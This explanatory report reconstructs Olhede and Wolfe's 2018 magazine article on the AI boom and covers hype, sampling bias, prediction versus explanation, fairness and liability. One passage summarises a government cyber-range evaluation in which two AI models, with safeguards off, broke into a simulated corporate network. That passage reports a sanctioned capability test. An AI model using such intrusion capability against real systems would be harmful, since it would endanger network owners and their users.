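# Sofia Olhede and Patrick Wolfe's "The AI spring of 2018"

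## What is "The AI spring of 2018", and who wrote it?

*The AI spring of 2018* is an article by the statisticians Sofia Olhede and Patrick Wolfe, published in *Significance*, a statistics magazine for general readers (volume 15, issue 3, pages 6–7). An "AI spring" is a period of fast-growing interest, funding and optimism in artificial intelligence (AI), as opposed to an "AI winter", when interest and money dry up. According to the one-sentence published summary, nations are racing for dominance in AI, and Olhede and Wolfe consider "the implications for statistics and statisticians". The article's text was not available for this report, so the account below reconstructs their position from their other writings of the time.

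The British Library's catalogue lists the article twice, with the same summary. One record has the date 29 May 2018 and the other has June 2018. It is probable that 29 May is the day the article went online and June is the month on the cover.

*Significance* has been published since 2004 and is now the official magazine of the Royal Statistical Society in Britain and its American and Australian counterparts. The Royal Statistical Society, on its page *Significance*, describes it as written by statisticians for anyone interested in data. Many readers are professionals, but others are curious people with no training in statistics, as its editor Anna Britten explained in *How to Be Published in Significance* (2023). She reminds contributors that it is "a magazine, not an academic journal" and wants articles that are accessible and not too technical. Two pages in the magazine leave room for an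 argument and an example or two, but hardly for derivations. Olhede and Wolfe's journal papers are a better source for the technical side of their thinking in 2018.

### The authors

Olhede was a professor of statistics at University College London (UCL) when the article appeared. She had studied mathematics at Imperial College London, finished her doctorate there in 2003, and moved to UCL in 2007. EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, made her a full professor of statistics from 1 April 2019 (EPFL notice, *Appointment of two Full Professors at SB*). She still held that post in October 2026 (EPFL page, *Sofia Charlotta Olhede*).

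Her doctoral thesis was about signals whose character changes over time. One tool for analysing such signals is the wavelet, a short wave-like function that separates a signal by both time and scale. She later worked on networks and on high-dimensional statistics, which deals with data with very many measurements on each case. According to EPFL, her methods have been used in fields including oceanography, ecology, neuroscience and finance. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics elected her a fellow in 2018, partly "for advancing research in data science".

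Olhede also worked on policy. While at UCL she co-chaired a commission on technology and the law for the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body in England and Wales, according to its page *Sofia Olhede*. She was also on a data governance working group run by the Royal Society and the British Academy, according to a speaker's biography from Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference in Lausanne. This policy work probably helps explain why so much of what she and Wolfe published in these years is about law and regulation.

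Wolfe came to statistics from engineering. He earned degrees in electrical engineering and music at the University of Illinois in 1998 and a doctorate at Cambridge in 2003, then taught at Cambridge and Harvard. In 2012 he joined UCL, where he became the founding executive director of its Big Data Institute. Purdue University's page *Provost Patrick Wolfe*, which gives these details, describes his specialty as the mathematical foundations of data science and lists him as a trustee of the Alan Turing Institute, the British national institute for data science and AI.

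Wolfe had left London by the time of the article. Deba Dutta, then provost of Purdue University in Indiana, announced in *New Dean of Science* (2017) that Wolfe would take over the university's College of Science on 17 July 2017. Wolfe became provost, the university's chief academic officer, on 1 January 2023, as Purdue University announced in *Wolfe named provost and executive vice president for academic affairs and diversity*. The radio station WBAA (2026) still gave him that title in July 2026.

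Olhede and Wolfe, both mathematical researchers, had overlapped at UCL for about five years and shared a technical interest in networks. In 2014 they published a method for summarising a large network by sorting its members into blocks and estimating how densely each pair of blocks is connected. By the time they wrote the magazine article, they had long worked together and one of them was running a faculty.

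### What else they wrote at the time

Olhede and Wolfe wrote three other texts together that are closely related to the article. *Significance* published one of them, *When Algorithms go Wrong, Who is Liable?*, half a year earlier, on 5 December 2017. It was another two-page column, about the spread of automated decisions into more areas of life and the legal and ethical questions that would probably change how people think about algorithms and the law.

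Olhede and Wolfe also wrote *The future of statistics and data science* (2018), a five-page paper in the journal *Statistics & Probability Letters* about their own discipline. Cheap sensors, storage and computing had produced data on a new scale, and the paper discusses how statistics could best contribute to studying it and sets out four implications for the field. The mathematics database MaRDI dates the paper to 20 June 2018, but they had probably finished it by the winter, since Nancy Reid's *Statistical science in the world of big data* (2018), which ends on the page before theirs begins, went online on 21 February.

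The longest of the three is *The growing ubiquity of algorithms in society*, published on 6 August 2018 in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. It introduces a collection of papers from a discussion meeting and covers law, bias, accountability, privacy and the effects of algorithms on behaviour. Olhede and Wolfe mention that the European Union's data protection regulation came into force in May 2018, so they were still working on the text at about the time the magazine article appeared.

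All four pieces fall within eight months, so the authors probably didn't change their minds much in between. But they were writing for different readers, and a point that matters in the August 2018 paper may have been left out of the two pages in *Significance*.

### Springs and winters

The seasonal metaphor in the title was in use by 1984, when a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence discussed "AI winter." The term was modeled on nuclear winter and described a chain reaction in which researchers would grow pessimistic, the press would follow, funders would cut their budgets, and serious research would stop.

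Accounts of this history usually begin in Britain in 1973. The Science Research Council, the main British funder of university science, had to decide which requests for AI money to support, so its head asked Sir James Lighthill for a review. Lighthill was an outsider to the field. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called him "a famous hydrodynamicist" in a review of his report. Lighthill openly presented his survey, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, as a lay person's view of the field after two months of reading and discussion with researchers. The Council published it with comments by four other scientists, and the whole is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (1973).

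Lighthill sorted AI research into three kinds of work: practical automation, computer models of the brain and of behaviour, and a "bridge" between them that consisted largely of building robots. He found some success, within narrow limits, in automation and modelling, but judged the bridge a failure. His main objection was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at every step, there are a thousand possible three-step plans to search and ten billion ten-step plans. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one, even with a somewhat faster computer.

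The report led to an almost complete stop in British funding for AI, the "first AI winter", according to Friedrich, Antes and colleagues in *Is there a role for statistics in artificial intelligence?* (2020). They date a second winter to 1987. Before then, companies had spent heavily on expert systems, programs that apply rules supplied by human specialists. These systems were expensive to maintain and tended to fail on unusual cases, and in 1987 the market for the special computers that ran many of them collapsed.

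The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the first of these winters in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (2023), published in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a computing society. Haigh found that the society's special interest group on AI grew from 1,241 members when the Lighthill Report came out to about 3,500 by the middle of 1978. In a follow-up in the same magazine, he places the real winter after the expert-systems bubble and calls it a slump of two decades. However, membership figures measure interest in AI and are weak evidence about British research grants. Most likely, the cuts of the 1970s were severe in Britain while the field as a whole kept growing, and the later slump was broader.

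Interest in AI picked up strongly from about 2012, and by 2018 governments were publishing national AI strategies. Olhede and Wolfe called this a spring, as did Maclure in *The new AI spring: a deflationary view* (2020). Anyone who calls a boom a spring reminds readers, intentionally or not, that earlier booms ended. This one had not ended by late 2026.

### Learning from examples, and two ways to build a model

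An algorithm is a set of instructions to follow exactly, which Olhede and Wolfe compare to a recipe. People wrote the rules for the expert systems of the 1980s one by one, whereas AI in 2018 relied on machine learning, in which the computer derives a rule from examples. Given ten thousand emails that people have marked as junk or not junk, for instance, it adjusts its rule until it sorts them well, then applies the rule to new mail. This is called supervised learning because the examples come with the right answers. In unsupervised learning, the algorithm gets no answers and looks for groups in the data, such as customers with similar habits.

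Neural networks, the methods behind much of the boom, are flexible formulas with a great many adjustable numbers. The computer runs through the examples repeatedly, changing the numbers a little each time to reduce the errors. Olhede and Wolfe point out that reusing the data this way makes neural networks much harder to understand mathematically than classical approximation, which uses the data once and adds up simple building blocks.

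Data science is a wider term and is loosely defined. In the August 2018 paper, it is a blend of statistics, computer science and mathematics that grew out of algorithms for extracting information from data. Friedrich and colleagues replace mathematics with the scientific field the data come from, so a data scientist in medicine would need to know some medicine. Statistics is only one part of data science under either definition, which helps explain why statisticians were discussing their place in it in 2018.

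One more distinction runs through the pair's writing, between explanation and prediction. They take it from a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. Suppose somebody wants to relate the rent of a flat to its size. In the explanatory framework, the analyst writes down a model of how the data arose, a simple rule with random variation around it:

rent = *a* + *b* × floor area + *ε*

Here *a* and *b* are unknown fixed numbers, and *ε* stands for everything the rule leaves out, which the analyst treats as random and describes with a probability distribution. The analyst uses the data to estimate *b*, the extra rent that goes with each extra square metre, and works out how uncertain that estimate is.

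In the predictive framework nobody has to specify how the data arose. The analyst looks for any function *f* of the available facts about a flat (size, street, age of the boiler, wording of the advertisement) that keeps the errors small on flats it has not yet seen. A common measure of error is the average of

(rent − *f*(facts))²

over such new cases. To estimate it, the analyst usually sets some of the data aside, fits *f* on the rest, and checks how well it does on the part set aside. If the errors are small, *f* has done its job, even if it contains a million numbers and no human can follow it.

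Each framework suits different work. Friedrich and colleagues give sales and weather forecasts as examples of prediction, and the search for risk factors for a disease as an example of explanation. Olhede and Wolfe call the predictive framework "very powerful" and credit it with the success of web search and product recommendations. They also describe a use that causes discomfort, in which an algorithm picks job candidates from their CVs and may take the font into account. The font might help predict who gets hired or does well, but most people would think it should not affect the decision. It might also correlate with gender or ethnicity, and an employer who does not know which relationships the algorithm relies on would have almost no way of finding out.

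## How did Olhede and Wolfe account for the AI boom and the hype around it?

The article's summary mentions a race between nations, which had become obvious in the ten months before publication. China's cabinet, the State Council, released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017. In the English version, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Without promising public money, it set targets for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The 2025 target was worth $59 billion at the exchange rate of the time, according to Business Standard's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017). The Council also admitted that China still trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end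 chips, and had far too few top researchers.

On 15 October 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti, who ran an AI company, published a review of the British AI industry with 18 recommendations. A press release, the UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017), said AI could bring £630 billion to the economy. A parliamentary committee published the House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018) on 16 April 2018, and ten days later ministers announced a "sector deal" between government and the AI industry. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* puts the support at up to £0.95 billion, of which up to £603 million was new money from government, industry and universities and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. In its foreword, ministers warned that if Britain chose to "wait and see", other countries would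 "seize the advantage". The press release for the deal, the UK government's *Tech sector backs British AI industry with multi million pound investment* (2018), gave a figure of £232 billion by 2030, little more than a third of the October estimate. The two estimates may well measure different things, but the press releases don't make that clear.

The French mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani presented *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* on 28 March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a national strategy a day or two later. The state would spend €1.5 billion over five years, with another €500 million from private sources, according to Campus France's *Strategy on artificial intelligence*. ARY News reported in *France prepares 1.5 billion euro push to foster AI research* (2018) that Villani wanted to double the pay of young researchers and triple the number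 of AI students within three years. In the edition of his report on the AI for Humanity website, Villani calls the United States and China the "current colossi" of AI and lists Britain among the emerging economies in the field, although British ministers were already describing their country as a world leader.

In the August 2018 paper, Olhede and Wolfe cite the Hall–Pesenti review on how data and algorithms are changing society. For ethics, they cite the Lords and Villani reports, which both call for new legal and ethical frameworks and say that AI should benefit humans. They don't cite China's plan or the sector deal. They also don't discuss rivalry between countries, so the magazine article probably said more about it.

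### Why the boom came when it did

In their August 2018 paper, Olhede and Wolfe attribute the boom to changes in technology, starting with data. Data used to be scarce and expensive, and researchers collected them according to a design fixed in advance, as in a clinical trial. By 2018, huge quantities were being generated as a by-product of other activities. Such data may not represent the population an analyst wants to study, but Olhede and Wolfe still consider them extremely useful because they help people make at least partial sense of complicated processes.

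The extra data mattered because an analyst can make a prediction method as complex as desired, but a more complex method takes more data to determine its exact form. Suppose, for example, that an analyst has data on 10,000 flats and predicts the rent of a new flat by averaging the rents of similar ones. If the analyst sorts the flats into ten size bands of equal number, each average rests on 1,000 flats. Sorting them by twenty districts and five age classes as well gives 10 × 20 × 5 = 1,000 groups, with only ten flats in each if they are spread evenly.

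An average of *m* flats differs from the true mean of its group by an expected squared error of *σ*²/*m*, where *σ*² is the variance of rents within the group. With *n* flats spread evenly over *k* groups, *m* equals *n*/*k*, so

expected squared error of each average = *σ*²*k*/*n*

If *σ*² stays the same, going from 10 groups to 1,000 makes this error a hundred times larger. The finer grouping may still predict better, since it captures real differences between districts and leaves less variation inside each group. But estimating the 1,000 averages as precisely as the original ten would take a million flats.

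The formula does not apply directly to neural networks, because they do not sort cases into fixed groups and large ones can predict well even when they have more adjustable numbers than examples. But they usually need a great many examples to beat simpler methods, and for a long time researchers had too few examples and too little computing power.

According to Olhede and Wolfe, faster computers and, "crucially, more data" made it practical in the mid-2000s to run algorithms that nobody had been able to use at scale. Neural networks in particular became competitive at recognising speech, recognising images and translating between languages. The papers they cite for these three successes date from 2012 to 2014, so the results that convinced other researchers came several years after the mid-2000s.

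The House of Lords committee gives much the same account, also starting in the mid-2000s with the work of Geoffrey Hinton's team in Toronto on neural networks with many layers. Alongside data and computing power, it gives more credit to better algorithms than Olhede and Wolfe do. It also mentions cloud computing, which let people rent computing power instead of buying machines, and free software such as Google's TensorFlow, which made models easier to build. Olhede and Wolfe mention rapid advances in algorithms, but their detailed account is mostly about old methods that finally had enough data and computing power to work. Both explanations are probably partly right.

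Olhede and Wolfe's account leaves out the role of money. The Lords committee observed that private companies had taken over from governments and universities as the dominant force in AI research, and that investment had reached unprecedented levels. Companies that need investors and customers have a reason to hype what they sell.

### Unrealistic hopes and overblown fears

Olhede and Wolfe write that public debate tends to swing between "unrealistic expectations" and "potentially overblown fears". They add that existential fears often dominate the debate at the expense of more immediate concerns about privacy and bias. Their only example of an existential fear is autonomous weapons "going haywire", and they do not mention machines that outthink people. They blame the swings on technology developing faster than the rules and ethical standards for using it. They recommend informed debate between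 disciplines that sets out the trade-offs clearly.

The news in 2018 carried both extremes. SCL's *AI: Making the UK Ready Willing and Able*, an article from a society for technology lawyers, quotes Elon Musk calling AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling it more profound than electricity or fire. The House of Lords committee judged many hopes and fears "out of kilter with reality" and thought the real opportunities and risks "far more mundane".

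The committee's witnesses disagreed about who was to blame for the hype. AI researchers blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. David Spiegelhalter, then president of the Royal Statistical Society, complained of "utter puff" in the media but held AI researchers and practitioners ultimately responsible for clarity. Two other witnesses accused scientists of exaggerating AI's potential in order to win grants.

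Olhede and Wolfe's claim that existential fears dominated the debate is weaker than their claim about hype, and they cite nothing for it. For their broader remark that the public narrative focuses on risk, they cite three articles in *Nature*, on opaque models, a "blind spot" in AI research, and bias. These topics are closer to the concerns they thought the public was neglecting. At the end of the paper, they also write that initial attention had gone to bias, privacy and the economic dangers of automation, which is hard to reconcile with their introduction.

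Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, a study of the British press from the same year, also points the other way. It analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives from industry, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Reporters often repeated companies' self-interested claims about the value of AI. Left-leaning outlets stressed ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics. This supports Olhede and Wolfe on inflated expectations but not on existential fears. However, six news outlets are only part of public debate, and O'Connor's remark suggests that people were more likely to click on some stories than others. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage,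 often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a later review of research on the terms of debate in several countries, also found many sensational stories about killer robots, although industry sources tended to lead the coverage.

Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher and statistician at Berkeley, blamed the label "AI" itself in a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. In the passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us*, he calls the term a mantra of technologists, academics, journalists and venture capitalists. He argues that the idea of a silicon intelligence rivalling our own distracts people because it enthrals and frightens them. He wanted people to focus more on systems that draw inferences and make decisions across a whole society, and that involve people and their environment as well as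 machines. In an extract posted by Digital Scholarship, he questions whether imitating human intelligence is the best way to build such systems, and says that efforts to imitate it had had limited success.

Jordan shares Olhede and Wolfe's complaint about distraction but explains it differently. A better name for AI would help if Jordan is right, but on Olhede and Wolfe's account the swings would continue under any name until regulation caught up. Maclure, a philosopher, wanted to scale back the claims made for AI in the new spring.

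### Were the expectations unrealistic?

Some sceptics of the period made predictions specific enough to check. A profile of Jordan in The Institute (2021), a magazine for engineers, highlighted the statement that computers would not match human abstract reasoning about real-world situations "for the foreseeable future". Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI, described "a general feeling of plateau" in the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an ‘AI winter’?* (January 2020). A month later the philosopher Floridi (2020) warned in *AI and Its New Winter* that anyone who talks of AI's seasons must expect winter to return.

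The plateau did not last. On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic posted a paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, with a counterexample described in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026). About a month earlier, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Mathematical proof is not reasoning about real-world situations, so these results do not strictly refute the prediction in Jordan's profile, but they make it look much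 less safe than it did in 2021.

Olhede and Wolfe never said which expectations they considered unrealistic, so the proofs do not show that they were wrong. But anyone who had predicted such results in 2018 would probably have been accused of hype. Calling an expectation unrealistic meant judging how far the methods could go, and many well-informed people underestimated them.

A model that can prove famous theorems may still earn too little to repay the money borrowed for it. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that share prices depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Reuters (November 2026), in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the largest cloud companies were on track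 to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

In 2018, the House of Lords committee expected investment to persist this time because companies were already using AI in real products, but it doubted that the excitement could last indefinitely. Its expectation about investment has held up well, though whether the excitement will last remains an open question. A fall in AI shares would not by itself show that the technology had failed.

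### Were the fears overblown?

Some people argued at the time that extreme risks deserved more attention. In a reply to the Lords committee, The Entrepreneurs Network, a think tank, urged it to keep an open mind about AI's long-term effects. The think tank recalled that Lord Kelvin had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. It also said that 14% of experts thought AI might soon be superintelligent and hostile. The anecdotes prove little, since eminent people have also dismissed many things that never happened. The figure is a better argument, because even a modest chance of a catastrophe can justify work on preventing it, and such work may take years. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that privacy, bias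 and unemployment were "mundane issues" compared with the existential risks of more advanced AI.

In 2026, some people still suspect that such warnings are themselves hype. A witness discussing Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release told a House of Commons committee that AI companies "cry wolf all the time", according to a UK Parliament transcript. The witness thought the statement was partly marketing. Companies do have a motive to make their products sound powerful, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has since tested the danger itself. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and had some extra starting access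 because of a setup error. The result falls well short of showing a threat to humanity, but it does show that fears of dangerous capabilities were not just a product of marketing.

The case that people neglected immediate harms rests on events that had happened by 2018. Olhede and Wolfe list a breach of nearly 150 million customers' data at the credit agency Equifax, the alleged sharing of more than 80 million Facebook users' data with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, and a health service's sharing of 1.6 million patients' records. They note that each case drew a considerable public response. But the response came after the data had been exposed or shared, and earlier attention might have prevented some of the damage.

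The disagreement is largely about whether concern about remote dangers takes attention away from present ones. Witnesses told the Lords committee that it did, and Olhede and Wolfe seem to have agreed, but neither group offered a measurement of this effect. The committee itself addressed both kinds of danger. Of the five principles listed in the UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), one protects people's data rights and privacy, and another bars AI from ever having the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" human beings.

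## What statistical questions did they think data-driven AI raises?

Olhede and Wolfe thought the public was neglecting privacy and bias, which are partly statistical problems. Their August 2018 paper discusses the statistics behind them. Much of the difficulty comes from found data, meaning data collected incidentally or for another purpose.

### Why more data does not remove sampling bias

Olhede and Wolfe say that having a lot of data does not generally stop bias from being a problem, though people tend to assume it does. In their example, a city learned about street problems through mobile phones, and the reports reflected where the phones were rather than where the streets were worst.

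Statisticians often measure the accuracy of an estimate by its mean squared error, the average of the squared error over many repetitions of the same data collection. It has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance measures how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next, and it normally shrinks as the data grow. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the truth. If some cases are more likely than others to enter the data, collecting more data in the same way leaves the bias unchanged.

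In an invented example, two districts have 100 street faults each, and residents report 80% of the faults in the richer district but only 20% in the poorer one. The city receives about 80 reports from the richer district and 20 from the poorer one, and concludes that the richer district has four times as many faults. If each district had 10,000 faults, the city would receive about 8,000 and 2,000 reports, and the ratio would still be four to one.

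In both cases the city estimates that the richer district has about 80% of the faults, when the true share is 50%. The bias is 0.3, and its square is 0.09. If residents report each fault independently, the variance is roughly 0.001 with 100 faults per district and 0.00001 with 10,000. So a hundred times as much data removes almost all of the variance, but the variance was only about 1% of the mean squared error with the smaller sample.

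The city can correct the counts by dividing each one by its reporting rate, since 80/0.8 and 20/0.2 both equal 100. But this works only if the city knows the rates, which it can't learn from the reports alone. If officials guess that residents of the poorer district report 40% of faults, they will estimate 50 faults there and still send too few crews. To find the real rate, they could run the kind of small designed survey that seemed unnecessary when found data were available, sending inspectors to a random sample of streets to check how many of the faults they find are already in the reports.

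The example closely resembles Street Bump, an app that Boston developed in 2011 and 2012. It used a phone's motion sensor and GPS to record where a car jolted. According to the Volpe Center, part of the US transport department, the city sent an inspection crew when many users recorded bumps in the same place. Requiring several reports can make the bias worse. Suppose the city sends a crew after three reports, and ten drivers a day pass a pothole on each of two streets. A street where eight of them run the app would get enough reports on the first day, but a street where only two do would not.

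A White House report quoted by SiliconANGLE (2014) warned that the app "could" steer services to wealthier neighbourhoods, because poor and elderly people were less likely to carry smartphones. The city had noticed the problem during a pilot with its own workers. This is evidence of a risk, but it does not show that poorer districts lost repairs. The app also corrected a different bias. Residents had mostly complained about potholes, but the sensors found four times as many sunk manhole covers, according to the City of Boston's *Street Bump*, and the city had 1,250 of the worst fixed.

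Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much damage a biased sample does. For the average of any quantity in a population,

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity, which measures how much it varies. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly being in the data goes together with having a high value. In the street example, half of all faults are in the data, so the square root equals 1. The standard deviation is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.6, so the error is again 0.3.

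Even a tiny correlation matters. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, the mean squared error is 0.005² × 99 × *σ*², or about *σ*²/400, the same as for a random sample of about 400 people. Analysts who ignore the bias would also give the larger sample a very small margin of error, so more data would make them more confident in a wrong estimate.

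The same thing happened with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys with official vaccination records. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37% on average, and the smaller one, with about 2,700, by 14%.

Found data can still be useful. Meng thinks it would be foolish to ignore a source like American unemployment insurance records, which cover more than 90% of the workforce but leave out federal employers. An analyst needs to know who is missing and how they differ from the rest.

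Complete data can also be biased if they accurately record an unfair world. Olhede and Wolfe mention that arrest rates may differ by race. An algorithm trained on every arrest in a country would learn whom the police arrest rather than who commits crimes. Collecting more arrest records could not fix this, because the data would already include every arrest.

### Prediction and explanation

An algorithm can predict well and still mislead people who use it to decide what to change. The hiring algorithm that reads the font of a CV is an example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 applicants prepare carefully and 100 do not, and that 80 of the careful applicants and 20 of the others use a certain font. Suppose also that 70% of the careful applicants and 30% of the others do well in the job, whatever font they used.

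Of the 100 people who used the font, 56 + 6 = 62 do well, compared with 14 + 24 = 38 of the 100 who didn't. An algorithm given only the font is therefore right to predict that people who used it are more likely to do well. But if a careers adviser tells all 200 applicants to switch to that font, it will no longer predict anything, and 100 of them will do well, exactly as before, because the association came from careful preparation, which the adviser did not change.

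Olhede and Wolfe point out that watching two variables move together is different from changing one and watching the other. Analysts can usually only watch. That may be enough for an employer filling this year's vacancies, at least until applicants learn that the font matters, but not for someone who wants to know whether a training course would help.

Olhede and Wolfe took their two frameworks, one explanatory and one predictive, from Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Breiman called the explanatory one the data modelling culture and the predictive one the algorithmic modelling culture. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first, and thought the profession was missing interesting problems as a result.

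Breiman had spent thirteen years as a consultant, and two of his projects show what he meant. One used a chemical compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into, to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. Breiman had data on 30,000 compounds and set aside 5,000 for testing. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, was 95% accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. The other project tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables. It failed because it raised too many false alarms. In both projects, Breiman could tell from the test data whether the predictions worked, without having to believe in a model of the chemistry or the weather.

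Breiman complained that data modellers present conclusions about their model's mechanism as conclusions about nature's. Several models may also fit the same data about equally well but give different pictures of what is going on. He recalled a study of university salaries that found a statistically significant effect of gender after controlling for 25 other variables. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, although the analysts had focused on the model and hardly asked whether they could answer the question with the data they had.

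Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, instead distinguishes explanatory from predictive modelling by purpose. The first tests a causal theory and the second predicts new observations, whatever the method, so the same regression could serve either purpose. Requiring a causal theory is stricter than requiring a description of how the data arose, because the equation for rent and floor area in the explanatory framework is not causal by itself. Shmueli observes that social scientists usually fit models of association to observational data and rely on their theory to justify a causal interpretation. An explicit model can therefore mislead as badly as an opaque one if the theory is wrong.

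She also explains why the best model for one purpose may be poor for the other. The expected squared error of a prediction is

noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias here comes from giving the model the wrong form, not from an unrepresentative sample. Someone testing a theory wants as little bias as possible, while someone making predictions wants the smallest total of noise, squared bias and variance. Suppose the age of the boiler affects a flat's rent, but only slightly. Leaving it out might add 4 units of squared bias, while estimating its effect from thirty flats might add 9 units of variance, so the model without it would predict better even though it is wrong.

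Researchers often confuse the two purposes. Shmueli cites a search of 1,072 papers in two leading information systems journals, which found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims. Only seven of those included proper predictive modelling or testing.

Olhede and Wolfe are less partisan than Breiman. They suspect people have found so many simple laws partly because they looked for them, and they doubt anyone could have discovered the workings of something like the weather from a little data. But they worry about the hidden relationships in complex models. A later commentary by a Cambridge statistician, *Statistical Modeling: Returning to its roots*, argues that the boundary between the two cultures has become very blurry. That is probably true of the methods, since many statisticians now use machine learning, but predicting an outcome is still different from knowing how to change it.

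### Fairness to individuals and to groups

An employer who worries about discrimination might delete gender from the data. The algorithm can still infer gender from the font or a career break, and the deletion may make matters worse. Suppose the algorithm learns from managers' past ratings, which understate women's performance by ten points. An analyst who knows this can add the ten points back, but only if the data show which employees are women.

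Olhede and Wolfe conclude that bias cannot be corrected without the sensitive information. This is a little too strong, since an outside auditor could hold the information and test the algorithm without giving it to the employer, though somebody still has to have it. They also note that the law may forbid using race or gender in a decision even where it seems predictive. A sensible rule might therefore keep gender out of the hiring decision but allow someone to record it to check for bias.

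Fairness also has more than one meaning. Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar treatment, and group fairness requires that membership of a group not determine the treatment. One common version of group fairness asks for equal success rates. For example, a bank that lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 60 might approve 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. To lend to 40 in each group, it would have to raise the minimum score for the first group and lower it for the second. It might then refuse someone in the first group with a score of 62 and accept someone in the second with 58.

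Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, replies that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. He argues that the conflict arises when people apply the measures without asking where the unfairness comes from. If the bank's scores understate how reliably the second group repays, the applicants with 58 and 62 may be equally good risks, and a lower bar for the second group treats similar people alike. If the scores are accurate, different bars need another justification, perhaps past injustice. Binns is convincing on the principle, but the bank still has to find out whether its scores are accurate, and its own data may not be enough to tell.

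A common way to protect the privacy of people in a dataset is to add random noise to the published figures. Noise of about ten hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it can ruin a count of 20. According to *Equity and Privacy* (2021), privacy protections necessarily hide the properties of small groups, and the resulting loss of accuracy can be uneven across the population. The paper suggests measuring this inequity and adapting decisions to it. Olhede and Wolfe also say that it may be impossible to give everyone in a dataset the same degree of privacy.

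### Who answers for an algorithm's mistakes?

Olhede and Wolfe imagine a rejected applicant asking an institution to explain its decision. The institution replies that it trained a ten-layer neural network and assessed it by mean squared error. They say this offers "the semblance of transparency, but very little meaning". The applicant does not learn which facts counted against them or what would have changed the result. Even an expert would struggle to work this out without the data, because the same training steps produce different rules from different data.

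This also makes it hard to assign blame. In Olhede and Wolfe's comparison of an algorithm with a recipe, a dish may taste bad because of the recipe or the ingredients. If one company supplies the data and another designs the algorithm, each can blame the other. The lawyer Chris Reed, writing in the same collection, proposed starting with legal liability and, after something goes wrong, analysing how the decision came about. Olhede and Wolfe think this may be difficult because many attributes in a large dataset behave alike, so an investigator may be unable to separate their effects. Another contributor, Hetan Shah, preferred to check whether an algorithm affects groups differently. This requires data on who belongs to which group, but not an explanation of how the algorithm works.

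Designers also have to choose what "performing well" means, and Olhede and Wolfe consider this the most crucial choice in designing an algorithm. They contrast good average performance with robustness, which limits the worst outcomes at some cost to the average. An invented example with 900 people in a majority and 100 in a minority shows who pays:

| | Errors in the majority | Errors in the minority | Total errors |
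|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) | 48 |
| Method B | 54 (6%) | 10 (10%) | 64 |

A designer who minimises the average error picks method A, and the minority then bears 30 of the 48 errors. A designer who wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible picks method B and accepts 16 more errors overall. Neither choice is a mathematical mistake. Since no algorithm can generally be best by every measure, Olhede and Wolfe ask which design choices might make a designer liable for negligence, but they do not answer the question.

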